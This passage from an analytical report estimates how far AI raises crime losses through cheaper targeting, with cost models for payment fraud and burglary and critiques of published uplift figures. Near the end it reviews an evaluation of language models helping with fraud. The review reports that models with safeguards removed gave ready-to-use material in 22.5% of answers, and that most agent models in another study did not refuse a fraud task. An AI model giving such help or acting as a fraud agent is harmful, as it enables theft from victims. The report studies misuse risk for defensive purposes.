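| Business payment fraud | Receiving accounts and payment checks | 10–50% | More small firms attacked | Weak |
| Ransomware and data extortion | Victims' willingness to pay | Under 10% | Demands closer to what each victim can pay | Moderate |
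| Blackmail over intimate images | Accounts and time spent on each victim | Under 10% | Little change | Weak |
| Ordinary burglary | Travel, risk and poor resale prices | About 5% | Little change | Good |
| Street robbery | Being there and getting away | Close to zero | Almost none | Moderate, but old |
| Burglary of wealthy homes, freight theft | Trained crews and buyers | 10–30% | Larger losses per theft | Weak |
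| Stalking of a victim who has moved | Finding the victim | Most of it | More victims found | Weak |
| Kidnapping of cryptocurrency holders | Knowing who holds how much | 10–30% | More attacks that end in payment | Moderate on leaks, none on AI |

Information can be a small share of a criminal's costs even when the lack of it limits the harm he does. A kidnapper may spend little on information because nobody will sell a reliable record of who owns what. If such a record became available, he could do far more harm than his savings on search costs would suggest.

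The size of a crime's existing losses matters as much as the percentage increase. A 10% rise in reported investment fraud losses would add about $865 million, as much as a 28% rise in business payment fraud losses. Cheaper targeting could therefore do most of its financial damage in a crime where it raises losses by only a modest percentage.

### Two estimates

Targeting could matter a good deal in business payment fraud. Suppose that without AI this fraud would cost Americans $3 billion a year, roughly the reported total for 2025. The estimate uses the earlier cost-share formula and an assumption about how many of the extra thefts get past payment checks and find an account to receive the money.

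In the middle case, targeting is 25% of the cost of an attempted theft and becomes 100 times cheaper, which cuts the total cost by about 25%. With an elasticity of 1, offenders attempt 33% more thefts. If half of the extra attempts succeed, losses rise by 16%, or $493 million. The last column shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Extra losses if only this changes |
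|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting's share of the cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | $165 million to $1.47 billion |
| Elasticity | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | $229 million to $1.15 billion |
| Extra thefts that succeed | 25% | 50% | 100% | $247 million to $987 million |
| Fall in the cost of targeting | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | $435 million to $499 million |
| All four together | $36 million | $493 million | $9.0 billion | |

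The estimated harm depends most on targeting's share of a crime's cost and hardly at all on how cheap targeting becomes. Financial records from fraud groups would therefore narrow the range of estimates more than another test of how cheaply a model can profile someone.

The high case looks implausible so far. Reported losses rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, from $2.95 billion to $3.05 billion, while models improved greatly. But the FBI's figures stop before the much stronger models of 2026, so losses could still rise later. The estimate also assumes that the average theft stays the same size. If offenders move to smaller firms, the number of victims will grow faster than the losses.

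For ordinary burglary, where targeting matters little, the starting level is the FBI's estimate of 1.1 million burglaries in the United States in 2019. The third row uses the earlier survey of prisoners to allow for burglars who act on impulse. In that survey, 12% usually planned their burglaries and another 37% sometimes did.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Extra burglaries if only this changes |
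|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting's share of the cost | 1% | 4.5% | 10% | 5,400 to 59,200 |
| Elasticity | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 12,400 to 51,400 |
| Burglars who would use the information | 12% | 49% | 100% | 6,200 to 51,300 |
| Fall in the cost of targeting | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 22,800 to 25,400 |
| All four together | 600 | 25,100 | 257,700 | |

In the middle case, burglary would rise by about 2%, too little to notice among ordinary yearly changes. Even the 23% rise in the high case would undo less than a quarter of the fall in burglaries between 2010 and 2019. The result again depends most on targeting's share of the cost. The formula leaves out any reduction in the burglar's risk.

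### Checking a claim of uplift

Four questions expose most of the problems in published claims about AI and crime.

- Who is the comparison group? A gap between criminals who use AI and those who don't measures uplift only if the two groups would otherwise have done equally well.
- Which stage did somebody measure? BioCatch counted 140% more phishing attempts in Britain in 2025, a year in which losses from unauthorised payments fell.
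- Is the result in money or in clicks? The researchers behind the "50 times" phishing claim measured only clicks.
- Who benefits from the number? Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. UK Finance stresses that 66% of the scams in which victims send the money begin online, and it wants technology companies to share the cost. Its figure may be right, but readers should know about the interest.

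Chainalysis reported in 2026 that scam operations with links to AI sellers earned 4.5 times as much as other operations. The comparison uses actual takings, which are a better measure than clicks, but large groups can more easily afford AI and may earn more for other reasons.

Suppose, for example, that 100 large operations earn $2 million each and 900 small ones earn $200,000 each. If 50 of the large ones and 30 of the small ones buy AI that does not raise their earnings, the buyers still earn $1.325 million on average, about 4.4 times the average of about $298,000 for everyone else.

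The comparison could also understate the effect of AI. A group that uses an ordinary chatbot, as the scam compounds did, but never pays a specialist seller in cryptocurrency could be classed as having no AI link. Following the same operations before and after they bought AI would be a much better test.

A 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. MIT withdrew it after security researchers objected that it had labelled well-known gangs as AI users without evidence. Safe Security sells tools for managing cyber risk, so it had a commercial interest in a high figure. The FBI's tag would give 0.4%, which is no more credible, because a company with locked files can't see how the attackers prepared. Even if 80% of attackers did use AI, many might have used it only to tidy up a ransom note.

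### Is everyone now a viable target?

WeLiveSecurity's *AI-powered OSINT* (2026), published by the security company ESET, argues that AI has removed the main obstacle to researching ordinary people. Criminals used to reserve such research for valuable targets because it took skill and hours of work. Now a model can quickly collect a person's posts, photographs and family connections, so everyone could be a viable target.

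ESET is right about the cost of research, as the phishing experiments showed. But cheaper research does not change how much people have saved or whether they will believe a criminal's story. In the earlier example of a million people, cutting the cost of a conversation to two cents made it worthwhile to approach about 77% of them, but only one in 1,000 would ever pay. Nearly everyone may be worth approaching, which is a nuisance to most people and a danger to the few who would pay, but most would not lose money.

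The FTC received about 421,000 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2024, and only 26% of those reports mentioned a loss.

### How much models help a would-be fraudster

Claims about AI can also be too reassuring. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether 14 language models would give useful help with romance fraud, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026). They asked each model a fixed series of 12 questions that followed a crime from planning to expansion. Some versions of the questions stated a criminal purpose and others gave an innocent one.

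A model graded more than 20,000 answers on two six-point scales. One scale measured whether the answer gave the criminal something ready to use, and the other whether it gave more than a web search would. On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored two or below, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% provided material that was ready to use or better. On the second scale, 67.5% scored two or below.

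Refusals explain much of this. Many of the questions openly mentioned crime, which a real fraudster would have no reason to do. Innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second. Two models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers, and one of them, a small, old model, had the highest predicted score for ready-to-use help. The test therefore measured the models' willingness to help at least as much as their ability.

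Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use sophisticated methods of bypassing safeguards or compare the models with people searching the web. Instead, experts judged what a search would have found. The grading model agreed fairly well with human graders, though on the first scale it agreed with them less closely than they agreed with one another.

The newest models in the test date from 2025. The test's finding may still hold for a beginner who puts simple questions to a well-guarded chatbot, because better safeguards can keep answers unhelpful even as models become more capable. But it is a poor guide to what current models can do as agents. Only one of the ten models in Squire's furniture fraud refused every time, and the others could act without a criminal having to follow their advice. Downloadable models without safeguards have also improved.

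Lack of information probably never limited most fraud. Scam compounds already knew how to run the crime, and chatbots mainly saved their workers time. A test that scores a model's advice will miss most of that saving. Measuring it would require comparing how many victims one worker can handle with and without a model.
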